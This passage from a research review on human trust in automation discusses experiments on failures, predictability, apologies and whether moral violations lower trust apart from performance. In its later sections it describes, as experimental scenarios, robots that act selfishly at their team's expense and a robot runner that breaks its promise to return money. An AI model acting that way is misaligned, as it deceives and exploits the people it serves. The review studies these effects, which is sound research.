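where trust is the level before the failure. At 0.90, a failure with three times the weight of a success takes 27 successes to repair. A machine that people trust highly therefore takes longer to regain its former rating, because each success tells them little they did not already believe.

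Experience makes the initial drop smaller. An operator who has seen the equivalent of 80 successes and 20 failures also starts at 0.80, but the same failure lowers her trust only to 80/103, or 0.78. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, a given fault lowers trust by the same amount on the fiftieth trial as on the fifth.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment that measured these changes directly. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a computer's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was right, and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

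| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

An error thus changed trust about three times as much as a success. This difference need not show a bias against the machine because, as with the dairy operator's forecast, an unbiased estimate of a good machine also moves further after a failure. If successes and failures are weighted equally and trust is at 0.80, a failure changes trust four times as much as a success. In the experiment, the ratio was 4.2 to 1.6 when both of the person's choices were wrong and 3.7 to 1.2 when both were right. Both ratios are below the four to one expected from an unbiased estimate of an 80% reliable aid.

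Final ratings are a better test of whether people gave errors extra weight. After 40 trials, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. In the long run, the Beta model would give 54, 67 and 82 with a failure weight of 2 and a success weight of 1. With equal weights, it would give 70, 80 and 90. If people used the scale as a success rate, the data suggest that they gave errors somewhat more weight than successes. They may not have used it that way, because its ends were labelled "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely".

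The table also suggests that people judged more than the computer's accuracy. Trust fell by 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation when the person switched to it and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 when the person ignored it and got the answer right. The computer had made the same kind of error in both cases. The researchers call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. An operator could defend it by saying that bad advice matters more when it does harm, but she would then be rating the harm done by the error as well as the computer's accuracy.

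Correct recommendations raised trust more when the person's own first choice had been wrong (by 1.9 points) than when it had been right (by 1.2). The researchers treat this as a bias too, but it is easier to justify, because a person learns more about an aid's usefulness when it corrects a mistake than when it agrees with a right answer. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite a finding by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) that automation loses more trust when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails at hard ones. An error on an easy task is stronger evidence that the automation will fail at harder ones, so a larger drop in trust may be sensible.

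### When the failure comes

In a 2012 experiment, Munjal Desai and colleagues tested whether the timing of a robot's unreliable periods matters. Twenty-four people operated a robot on difficult runs that forced them to use its autonomous mode, and the researchers lowered its reliability during different parts of the run. The drops in reliability reduced trust and changed how often and when people switched between modes. In a regression analysis, however, trust was more closely linked to people's own actions than to the robot's performance. A person who steers badly after taking over may therefore rate the robot lower for a poor run they partly caused.

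In 2013, Desai and colleagues also asked participants about their trust during the run. The ratings showed that early failures reduced trust, which a questionnaire at the end would have missed. Trust also showed inertia, meaning that it changed gradually and lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability.

The Beta model can explain why a questionnaire at the end would miss the loss. Suppose the operator who starts with 8 successes and 2 failures sees 20 more successes and one failure with a weight of 3. Her trust immediately falls from 0.80 to 0.62 if the failure comes first, but only from 0.93 to 0.85 if it comes last. In both cases she ends with 28 successes against a failure weight of 5, so her final trust is 0.85. Lee and Moray's equation instead predicts lower final trust after the late failure, because an early one would have almost no remaining effect by the end. An experimenter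 could test the two models by comparing final ratings after early and late failures of the same size.

A poor start can also do lasting damage to trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* builds on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which an aid advised people whether an image contained more blue or more orange. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid improved. In another group, whose aid started at 70%, trust rose as the aid improved.

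The fall in trust in the improving aid may have been reasonable, because participants received no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right. The two colours were also almost equally common, so people could not easily check for themselves. Someone who had decided early that the aid was guessing might have had little chance to notice that it had become accurate. The result is therefore weak evidence that people keep holding early errors against a machine, though it better supports the idea that they need to see an improvement before they trust the machine more.

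Trust can return quickly when people can see that the machine is working again. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 experiment on automated driving, measured the trust of 20 people at eight points in a drive with two early failures. Trust fell significantly after the first failure. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, trust was already rising significantly, and it continued to rise at later measurements. Drivers can watch the car hold its lane from one second to the next. Recovery took several trials in the pasteuriser experiment, where operators had to wait to see how much good juice they had made.

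### Swarms, teammates and human partners

A robot swarm can fail partially, which lets researchers vary the size of a failure. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 people supervise a simulated swarm of 256 robots as it searched for targets. Each person completed six three-minute trials in random order and earned ten cents for each target found. One minute into each trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots stopped working properly, and the person could then change the swarm's direction once.

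| Measure | 5% of robots degraded | 50% of robots degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.09 |
| Willingness to rely on the swarm, from 1 to 5 | 3.60 | 3.22 |
| Average time before redirecting the swarm | 33 seconds | 14 seconds |

All three differences were in the direction the performance view predicts, but none was statistically significant. The pandemic cut recruitment short, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small. Each participant's intervention also changed what the swarm did next, so two people with equally damaged swarms could see quite different searches.

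The trustworthiness score is also hard to interpret because it averages three ratings of whether the swarm was reliable, had the person's best interests in mind and stuck to stable principles. The score fell by 0.58. All three ratings could have fallen by that amount, which would mean that damage to the robots made people doubt the swarm's good will. Or the reliability rating alone could have fallen by 1.74, which would mean that people only thought the swarm worked less well.

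A later online study by the same group, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, did find that people were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms, even after the researchers controlled for the number of targets found. People also thought that degraded swarms kept together less well and avoided obstacles less successfully. The performance view can explain this reluctance if people treat broken robots as a sign of worse results to come. A supervisor who has lost half her swarm has good reason to expect it to find fewer targets in future, even if it has found many so far.

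Failures can also change how people treat a machine they work with. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, had 54 people work with a virtual robot to move boxes out of a simulated house, including some that took two to carry. Everyone played two games, and in the second the robot failed for half the participants. Those who experienced the failure trusted the robot less, liked it less and became less trustworthy partners themselves. Boredom or practice can't easily explain the difference, because the other half also played two games but without a failure.

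Participants liked the robot less after its error, even though a robot can drop a box without being unfriendly. They may have resented losing points, or one bad impression may have affected all their ratings. So a lower rating for a quality other than competence doesn't prove that people found new evidence about that quality.

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2019) found that people's confidence in an agent fell after an error even when the agent explained its reasoning. This fall may be reasonable, because an explanation can reveal that the error came from a bad rule that will cause more errors. For example, a pump controller would deserve less confidence if it explained that it had ignored a thermometer because the reading conflicted with its plan than if it gave no explanation.

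People also lose trust in other people who make errors. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues compared human and automated partners in two experiments on simulated process control. Faults lowered trust in both kinds of partner. Trust was related to handing over work in the same way for both, but less strongly for human partners. In the second experiment, people deciding whether to give work to a human partner, but not an automated one, also considered how trustworthy the partner would think them. With an automated partner, the decision depended on the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence, as in the rule that Lee and Moray proposed in 1994.

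This comparison supports the performance view for process controllers, because operators' social concern about their human partners did not affect how they used the automation. But the experiments involved only faults in a process controller, so they give no evidence about how operators would react to a controller that lied to them.

### Which part of trust falls

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, provide some evidence on which part of trust changes. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it brought them foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. In each task the robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face, then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second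 chance. Participants completed the 14-item TPS-HRI, Schaefer's short trust scale, at each stage.

| Stage | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Before working with the robot, participants had rated their trust in it at 65.3. A failure lowered trust by about 20 points and left it well below this starting level, although the robot had just succeeded at the same kind of task. The apology restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

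The individual items show that the failure mostly damaged the robot's perceived competence. Ratings of how well it met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 in the delivery task and from 81 to 42 in the counting task. When the researchers grouped the items for the delivery task, competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s, while warmth fell only to the mid-60s. After the apology, warmth rose to the high 70s, but competence recovered only to the low 60s. Much of the recovery in the total score therefore came from people finding the robot pleasant, which would not improve its deliveries.

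People liked the robot more than before but remained doubtful about its work, so a supervisor who saw only the total would think that trust had returned to its starting level. This supports the critics' claim that trust has separable parts, though it doesn't show that people came to doubt the robot's honesty or ethics. The study had no group that saw a failure without an apology, so some of the recovery might have come from time passing or from answering the same questions again.

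### Telling the explanations apart

Judging whether a drop in trust is reasonable requires a standard. Suppose a researcher tells an operator that a controller succeeded in 900 of its last 1,000 batches, and she believes it. After one more failure, the record is 900 out of 1,001, or 89.9%. If she now expects only 70 successes in the next 100 batches, she has overreacted. But if the researcher says only that the controller is "90% reliable", she may give this claim no more weight than ten batches she had watched herself. One failure would then lower her estimate from 9/10 to 9/11, or 82%, so a drop of eight points would be reasonable.

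An experimenter who wants to detect overreaction should therefore state the machine's record, check that participants believe it, and ask for a forecast as well as a trust rating. If the forecast falls much further than the record justifies, people have overreacted. Something besides expected performance has changed if trust falls while the forecast stays near 90%. Most of the experiments above can't be used to distinguish these cases. In the picture experiment, for example, participants did not know the computer's error rate, so they had good reason to revise their estimates as they went along.

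The experimenter also needs separate ratings of competence, honesty and good will before and after the error. Even then, all three ratings can fall because participants are annoyed. A stronger design keeps the failure the same and varies its cause. Hamdan and colleagues suggest telling some participants that rough terrain has damaged the swarm's robots and others that an enemy has corrupted its algorithms. The same number of robots would fail in both groups, but only the second group would have reason to wonder whose purposes the swarm now serves. The experimenter would have to ensure that both groups expect the same number of future failures, since a corrupted swarm may also seem likely to find fewer targets.

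A comparison group that sees no error, like the one Centeio Jorge and colleagues used, shows how much trust would have changed without the error. Researchers who study apologies could add a group that sees the robot succeed again without apologising. If the robot's competence rating recovered but its warmth rating did not, that would be good evidence that people judge the two separately.

### Following a robot that has failed

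Some people follow a robot even after watching it fail. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot towards an exit they had not used before, although they could have left the way they had come in.

Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether its earlier failure lowered trust. Only thirteen people had seen it fail, so the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%. They may also have thought that the robot, though bad at finding meeting rooms, had special instructions for emergencies, or that the researchers would not let it lead them into danger. In 2017, Robinette and colleagues reported the more usual result, that a single mistake by a robot significantly lowered people's trust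 in later interactions.

Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. In a home, forty people met a robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to throw away someone's unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were not significantly less likely to do what it asked.

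Participants may have complied because they assumed the researchers had approved the requests, or because refusing felt awkward. They also lost nothing by killing a plant with orange juice. In the box-moving game, by contrast, helping the robot took time that people could have spent on their own boxes, and those who had seen it fail became less helpful. A loss of trust may therefore change behaviour mainly when people could lose something by relying on the machine and have a good alternative. To test this, an experimenter could pay people for leaving a building quickly, show them a second exit and vary only whether they had seen the robot get lost.

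## Whether predictability matters apart from reliability

A machine that errs more often is usually also harder to predict, so when people lose trust after errors, the cause may be lower reliability, lower predictability or both. Writers on trust sometimes don't distinguish the two. For example, *Building trust in the age of human-machine interaction* calls predictability a central dimension of trust in robots, but supports this with the claim that dependable and consistent actions lead to trust, and a dependable robot is reliable as well as predictable.

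To separate predictability from reliability, an experimenter must keep the error rate the same and change only the pattern of the errors. This can change predictability more when the machine is less reliable. If a machine is right 70% of the time, a person who learns the pattern can improve the accuracy of her forecasts of its success from 70% to 100%, compared with only 95% to 100% for a machine that is right 95% of the time. But she may also be able to predict how a machine will be wrong, as with the drill that always misses to the left, and an experimenter can vary this at any error rate.

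### A missile game with constant and random errors

Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust*, varied the direction in which an automatic aiming agent missed. They analysed the same experiment further in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (2021). Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a computer game in which missiles fell towards cities at the bottom of the screen. The agent moved the crosshair, but only the person could fire, and the person could take over the aiming at any time. Each shot exploded in a small circle and destroyed any missile inside it.

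Two of the agents had a constant error. They aimed off target in the same direction, such as above and to the right, for as long as a participant played with them. Their aim also had some random scatter, so a player could foresee the general direction of a miss but not the exact spot. Two other agents missed in random directions. In each pair, one agent hit about 70% of the missiles when it played alone in a simulation, and the other hit about 30%. A fifth agent aimed perfectly.

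Everyone first played without an agent and then with all five, in varying orders. With each agent they played three rounds of 90 seconds, in which a new missile appeared every four seconds, then every two, then every second. They therefore had about 150 missiles per agent to notice a pattern. After each round they rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11, and after each agent they rated their workload.

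| Agent | Trust | Missiles destroyed | Hits per 100 shots | Seconds in control per round | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, constant error | 7.82 | 82% | 60 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Reliable, random error | 6.28 | 72% | 53 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Unreliable, constant error | 2.16 | 60% | 50 | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| Unreliable, random error | 2.17 | 58% | 47 | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| No error | 10.61 | 98% | 86 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
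| No agent | – | 64% | 57 | 25.1 | – |

In both papers, the method section labels as reliable the two agents that the results treat as unreliable. The labels above follow the results tables in the 2021 paper. They also fit the scores, since people destroyed more missiles with the agents labelled reliable than they did alone, and fewer with the agents labelled unreliable.

Among the reliable agents, people trusted the one with the constant error 1.54 points more (*d* = 0.86). They also spent half as long correcting its aim (*d* = 0.81) and reported less workload (*d* = 0.62). The researchers had matched the two agents by checking that their simulated scores did not differ significantly. That check does not rule out a small difference in accuracy, but such a difference would hardly explain effects this large.

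Among the unreliable agents, the constant error made no difference to trust. Both ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to differ. Daronnat and colleagues acknowledge that these agents were too inaccurate for people to easily see how their errors differed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that predictability stops mattering once a machine is unreliable enough. Even with these agents, people reported slightly less workload when the error was constant (*d* = 0.26).

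### Trust in the agent and the team's score

A player can learn to correct a constant error. If the crosshair always sits too high and too far to the right, she can move it down and to the left before she fires. With a random error, she has to work out a new correction for every shot. Each of the reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles alone, but with a person's help the score rose to 72% for the agent with the random error and 82% for the one with the constant error.

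People may therefore have trusted the predictable agent more because they did better with it. The averages fit this explanation well. From the reliable agent with the random error to the perfect agent, the score rose by 26 percentage points and trust by 4.33 points, or about 1.7 points of trust for every 10 points of score. Replacing the random error with the constant one raised the score by 10 points and trust by 1.54, nearly the same rate. The fit is weaker when performance is measured in hits per 100 shots. Better results then account for only about 0.9 of the 1.54 points, and predictability itself could account for the rest. Three averages are too few to settle the question, but they show little that only predictability could explain.

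Players may also have judged an agent by how much work it gave them. Across the experiment, trust correlated more strongly with the time players spent in control (−0.80) and with workload (−0.73) than with the share of missiles they destroyed (0.61). With the unreliable agent that missed at random, they spent slightly longer aiming than they had with no agent. The causation could also run the other way, since a player who distrusts an agent will take over more often, which increases the player's workload.

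Whichever explanation is right, the result is hard to explain on the strictest performance view, because people trusted one reliable agent more than the other even though both were about equally likely to be correct in their next action. A broader performance view can explain it. If trust is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals, she has reason to place more trust in an agent whose errors she can easily correct.

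To test whether predictability matters apart from the team's results, an experimenter could have participants watch the two reliable agents aim and fire without being able to correct them. Each agent would destroy 70% of the missiles, and participants would then rate their trust in it. If they still trusted the agent with the constant error more, the team's results could not be the reason. Participants should also mark where they expect the next shot to land, to show whether they have noticed the pattern in the errors. Daronnat and colleagues did not ask players how predictable the agents were, so nobody knows how many had noticed the pattern.

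*Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2021) reports a related experiment that compared three types of error. Twenty-four people played a game with agents that performed about equally well but aimed inaccurately (slips), left targets out (lapses) or chose targets in the wrong order of priority (mistakes). Slips and mistakes harmed performance more than lapses did, and slips reduced reliance more than mistakes did. This may be because players can see at a glance that an agent has ignored a missile, but must check every shot when an agent's aim is slightly off. The results support the view that a machine's success rate alone does not determine how people use it.

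### Constant and random faults in the pasteuriser

Reviews of trust in automation often repeat a finding from Muir and Moray's work with a simulated pasteuriser, that a small fault of varying size lowers trust more than a larger constant one. According to Jieun Lee, the operators trusted the pump most when it had no error, less when it had a constant error and least when it had a random one. The order was the same for errors in the display.

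*Trust in automation. Part II* reports that operators' trust generally changed very little as they gained experience with the pump, with a few exceptions. According to Jieun Lee's account of the results, trust tended to grow over successive runs when the pump had no error or a constant one, but not when its error was random. One would expect this if operators gradually learn to work around a constant fault.

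In Jieun Lee's own repetitions, the results for the display followed the same order. All figures are averages out of 100.

| Flow display | Overall trust, first repetition | Overall trust, second repetition | Trust in the display, second repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83 | 84 | 75 |
| Constant error | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Random error | 75 | 75 | 60 |

For overall trust, only the difference between the correct display and the randomly wrong one was statistically significant. As the last column shows, operators trusted a display with a constant error almost as much as a correct one, but trusted a randomly wrong display significantly less than either. The random error also reduced their trust in the pump's control of the flow, while the constant error hardly affected it.

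These figures could mean that operators forgive an error they can predict, or that they did not notice it. A reading that jumps about is visibly wrong, but one that is always 10% too high looks as steady as a correct one, and an operator can discover the error only by comparing the reading with something else, such as the level in the vat. In the first repetition, even operators who noticed errors could not describe how the errors differed, so few could have been correcting for a constant one. Some of the trust in the constantly wrong display was therefore probably misplaced.

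For faults in the pump itself, the order was different. In both repetitions, average trust was lowest with the constant fault, at about 76, and was 80 or 81 with either no fault or a random one. The differences were not statistically reliable. They also do not contradict the original finding, because the constant fault was about six times as large as the random one. The constant fault was 10%, while the random fault had a standard deviation of 2%, so its typical error was about 1.6%. The constant fault also did more harm. In the first repetition, operators correctly pasteurised 91% of the milk with the constant fault and 95% with the random one.

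A fair comparison would use constant and random faults of the same average size, such as 10%, and give operators enough practice to learn the constant one. The experimenter could then ask them to predict the actual flow at a given setting. If trust was higher only among operators who predicted the flow correctly, that would be good evidence that predictability was the cause.

### Telling people where a machine errs

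Predictability depends on what a person knows as well as on what the machine does, so an experimenter can change it without changing the machine. Daronnat and colleagues discuss an experiment of this type by Fan and colleagues (2008), who were interested in automation that fails systematically. Sixty teams, each with one person and two software agents, had to detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. Telling people about the agents' errors helped them calibrate their trust and so perform better, but too much of this information could quickly overload them.

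Knowing where an agent makes its errors helps an operator decide when to rely on it, even if its overall reliability stays the same. Suppose an agent assesses 100 reports and gets 20 wrong, all of them among the 30 reports that concern helicopters. An operator who knows only that the agent is 80% reliable must either check all 100 reports or accept 20 errors. An operator who also knows that the errors occur only in helicopter reports can check those 30 and safely accept the other 70.

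This type of information does not always raise trust ratings. Jieun Lee reviews research on partly automated cars in which drivers told about the system's limits trusted it less at first than drivers who were not told. This is not surprising, because the drivers learned that the car fails as well as when it fails. A driver who had assumed that the car could always hold its lane should trust it less after learning that it loses the markings in heavy rain, but she has no new reason to doubt it on a dry road. A single rating of trust in the car combines the two situations, so it can fall even though the driver now knows better when to rely on the system. Researchers could avoid this by asking about rain and dry weather separately.

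The timing of the information seems to matter too. Jieun Lee also reviews an experiment by Du and colleagues (2019) in which drivers trusted an automated car more when they received information before it acted than afterwards. Drivers who get an explanation first can expect the event, rather than having it explained after it has surprised them.

Rosenthal and Carter (2021) tested whether such information also changes behaviour. They told some supervisors how a robot would behave, then measured how willing supervisors were to work on their own task while the robot worked by itself. The explanation helped counteract the effect of seeing an unfamiliar robot in an unfamiliar place. Because it changed the supervisors' expectations but not the robot's performance, this is better evidence than the missile game that foresight itself affects reliance. The supervisors may still have taken the explanation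 as a sign that the robot was competent.

### Surprising actions that turn out to be right

A machine can also be reliable without being predictable, if it reaches the right result in a way that nobody expected. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Journey or the Destination* that this may become more common as robots become more autonomous. People can tell such robots what to achieve and leave the method to them, so a robot may choose a method that its human partner would not have. For example, a robot that has to reach an injured person may turn away from the shortest corridor because its sensors detect a weak floor. To its partner, who cannot see the floor, the robot seems to be going the wrong way.

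The partner can reasonably trust the robot less at that moment, even if she cares only about performance. Suppose that 10% of the robot's decisions are errors, and that 90% of its errors and 10% of its correct decisions surprise her. In 100 decisions she will see nine surprising errors and nine surprising correct decisions, so a surprising decision has a 50% chance of being an error. Her estimate of the chance of error should rise from 10% to 50% when the robot turns away, and fall again when it arrives safely.

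Trust that stayed low after the safe arrival would be harder to explain on the performance view. People might dislike surprises in themselves, or they might attribute the success to luck. An experimenter therefore needs to collect trust ratings before and after people learn the outcome, and to vary the outcome separately from the surprise. Kox and colleagues tested how trust depends on the outcome and on transparency, so their results allow a comparison between a robot that fails and one that reaches its goal.

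In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons and colleagues consider what a search-and-rescue robot in a city should do after it surprises its partner. Research on restoring trust has concentrated on apologies, but they point out that an apology may be inappropriate after unexpected behaviour, because the behaviour may not have been an error. If the robot apologised for avoiding the weak floor, its partner could reasonably conclude that it should have taken the corridor. Lyons and colleagues propose explanations instead. If the robot reports the weak floor, its partner can judge the decision without waiting for the outcome, and can expect a similar detour next time.

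*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, argues that a robot's behaviour needs to be understandable as well as predictable. For example, the partner could not have predicted the detour, but she could understand it once she knew about the floor. A robot that refuses an order is also less predictable, and people may or may not understand why it refused. When a machine is valuable mainly because it notices what people miss, designers can probably do more to make its surprising actions understandable than to prevent them.

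### When to prefer the more predictable machine

An operator sometimes has to choose between a reliable machine and a less reliable one with more predictable errors. Suppose that machine A is right 90% of the time and errs at random, while machine B is right 80% of the time but always fails on a type of case that the operator can recognise. With A, she cannot tell which results are wrong, so she gets 90% right. With B, she can do that 20% of cases herself. If she gets 95% of them right, the total correct is 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 99%.

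The advantage depends on how well she can do B's difficult cases. If *h* is the share of them that she gets right, B is the better choice when

*h* > (reliability of A − reliability of B)/(1 − reliability of B)

Here the threshold is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so she needs to get more than half of the cases B gets wrong right. If she would get those cases wrong too, she should choose A, even though she can foresee every one of B's failures. If she chooses B, she also needs time to do 20 cases in every 100 herself. In the missile game, an agent that hit only 30% of the missiles needed so much correction that people did no better with it than without it, although its errors were always in the same direction.

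When nobody corrects the errors, a constant error can do more harm than a random one of the same size. Suppose a pump should deliver 100 litres to each of 100 batches. If it always delivers 10 litres too much, it will use 1,000 litres too much in total. If its error is random with a standard deviation of 10 litres, the excesses and shortfalls will partly cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by about 100 litres. An operator who leaves the pump running overnight should therefore prefer the random error, though one who monitors it closely might prefer the constant one.

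An operator may also predict exactly what a machine will do and object to it. For example, a controller might always save steam, even when this harms the milk. If the operator can't change that setting, her accurate prediction gives her a reason to switch the controller off.

A useful pattern can change without warning. If an engineer repairs the drill that always misses to the left and does not tell the operator, the operator will keep shifting her marks to the right, and every hole will be too far to the right because the drill is now accurate.

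## Whether trust changes when performance stays the same

If people trust a machine only because it is reliable and predictable, evidence that it lied or acted selfishly should not change their trust while its reliability and predictability stay the same. An experimenter can test this by keeping reliability at, say, 90% and comparing people's trust in an honest machine with their trust in a dishonest one.

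### What has to stay the same

"Performance" can mean the machine's skill, the result for the person, or the result the person expects next time, and an experimenter who holds one constant may still change another. Suppose two controllers at a dairy each spoil one batch of milk in ten, one because a valve sticks and the other because its maker programmed it to save steam even when that spoils milk. The dairy loses the same amount of milk with either, but the operator may expect an engineer to fix the valve, and expect the other controller to spoil more milk when steam gets more expensive. If she trusts the steam-saving controller less, she may simply be predicting that it will spoil more batches. An experimenter could check this by asking her to forecast how many batches each controller will spoil.

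An unethical act may also look like an error. A warehouse robot that takes a colleague's parcels might be claiming credit for them or misreading the labels. In Ullman and Malle's 2019 experiment, participants lost both performance trust and moral trust in robots that ignored procedures. An experimenter therefore needs to make clear why the robot acted as it did, and to ask participants afterwards what they thought the reason was.

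The choice of measure also affects what a result can show. If people rate a robot as less ethical after it cheats, they have noticed the cheating, which is compatible with the performance view. Defenders of that view would have more to explain if people also stopped relying on the robot for work it does as well as before.

### A robot that scores points for itself

*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes an online game, built by Zahra Rezaei Khavas and colleagues, in which a player and a robot search a grid for hidden targets over ten rounds. The robot can perform poorly or act selfishly, and either does the same harm to the team.

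| Target | Effect on the team's score | Effect on the collector's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

The player can't watch the robot search. After each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, and only then learns what the robot collected. A robot that picks up red circles violates performance trust because it harms the team and gains nothing, while one that picks up pink triangles violates moral trust because it gains by harming the team. If a robot collects four stars and six harmful targets, accepting its score lowers the team's score by 200 points whether the harmful targets are circles or triangles.

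In *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral-Trust?* (2024), Khavas and colleagues had about 100 people play a game with a robot and measured trust mainly by whether players accepted or discarded the robot's score. Players also completed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). The researchers reported that a moral violation damaged trust more than a performance violation of the same size and with the same consequences. Critics of the strict performance view would expect this result, and that view can't explain it if players expected the same future losses from both robots.

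However, players may have expected different losses. A robot that earns 100 points from every triangle has a reason to keep taking them, while one that collects circles gains nothing from triangles and might stop taking them.

Players also had to remember what each shape meant. Anyone who forgot that triangles reward the robot would have seen two equally bad robots, so forgetting would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Trivedi and colleagues designed a three-dimensional version, set in an office, to make the meanings more obvious. Fire extinguishers help the team, fires harm it, and a "life potion" benefits whoever collects it at the team's expense. The potion may be ambiguous, though, since a robot that takes it could seem to be sensibly keeping itself in working order.

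### Poor skill, self-interest and broken promises

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used a different game and found much less evidence that the cause of a loss matters. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, had 44 people play a banker with $50 of real money. In each of five rounds, the banker lent between $1 and $13 to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn more money and then chose how much to send back. The runner was either a person or a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The researchers had recorded all the runner's actions in advance.

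The runner behaved well at first, then let the banker down in rounds three and four. Each participant saw one of the following violations.

| Violation | What the runner did |
|---|---|
| Ability | Ran into buildings and searched places with no boxes |
| Benevolence | Collected mainly red boxes, whose earnings only the runner could keep |
| Integrity | Collected boxes as well as before, but sent back less than promised |

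The banker received the same amount back in all three cases. The loans measured behaviour, and after each round participants rated the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity on 17 statements.

Ratings and loans both fell after the violations. The ability violation lowered ratings of ability more than the other types did, but the type of violation made no significant difference to ratings of benevolence or integrity, or to the size of the loans. The pattern of ratings was similar for the human and the robot, though participants lent more to the robot than to the human after a violation of any type.

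The loans fit the performance view if bankers cared only about how much money came back. The ratings are harder to interpret. Bumping into buildings is not evidence of unfairness, yet it lowered a runner's integrity rating about as much as breaking a promise did. People may not have distinguished lack of skill from bad faith, or annoyance may have lowered every rating, as it may have in the box-moving game. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that the reason for a violation matters less when a task depends heavily on performance.

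The experiment was also too small to rule out substantial differences, and Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered. With only about 14 participants for each type of violation, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of robot performance in Hancock and colleagues' review. Alarcon and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have wondered why a robot would want money, but that wouldn't explain why the type of violation made so little difference with the human runner.

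*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises the wider project, for which the laboratory collected data from 204 people in person and 953 online. In the first study, the runner performed equally well throughout but sometimes returned less money than promised, without explanation. Participants rated it as less trustworthy, were less willing to be vulnerable to it and took fewer risks with it, whether it was a human or a robot. Trust can therefore fall while a machine's skill stays the same. But the banker lost money, and a defender of the performance view could count that as worse performance.

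The second study used only human partners and included a control group that saw no violation. Its results were the opposite of what Khavas and colleagues found. Ability violations lowered ratings and loans the most, while the effects of benevolence and integrity violations did not differ.

The two games give players different evidence, which may help explain the disagreement. In the Air Force game, bankers watch the runner make mistakes in the maze, but nobody tells them how much it earned, so they must work out that it has cheated. Alarcon suspected that some online participants had forgotten what the red boxes meant, and later added a reminder. In the search game, players learn about both circles and triangles from a report of what the robot collected. An ability violation may look worse in the maze because it is easier to see.

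In the third study, the researchers compared all three types of violation by human and robot partners in person. Trustworthiness ratings fell more for the robot than for the human after ability and benevolence violations, but not after integrity violations. Alarcon describes the effect on behaviour inconsistently, reporting no difference in risk-taking between types of violation in the results but later writing in the discussion that ability violations had the strongest effect on both ratings and risk-taking.

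The fourth study, conducted online, examined people's expectations of automation. People who saw a machine as either perfect or useless lowered their ratings of the robot's benevolence more than others did after a violation. Disappointment with a robot's work may therefore affect how people judge its good will.

### One explosion with two explanations

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, avoided the problem of hidden motives by having the machine state its reason. They object to earlier experiments with greedy or selfish robots, because robots have no such motives. More realistically, a robot might harm someone by choosing one legitimate goal over another, such as speed over safety.

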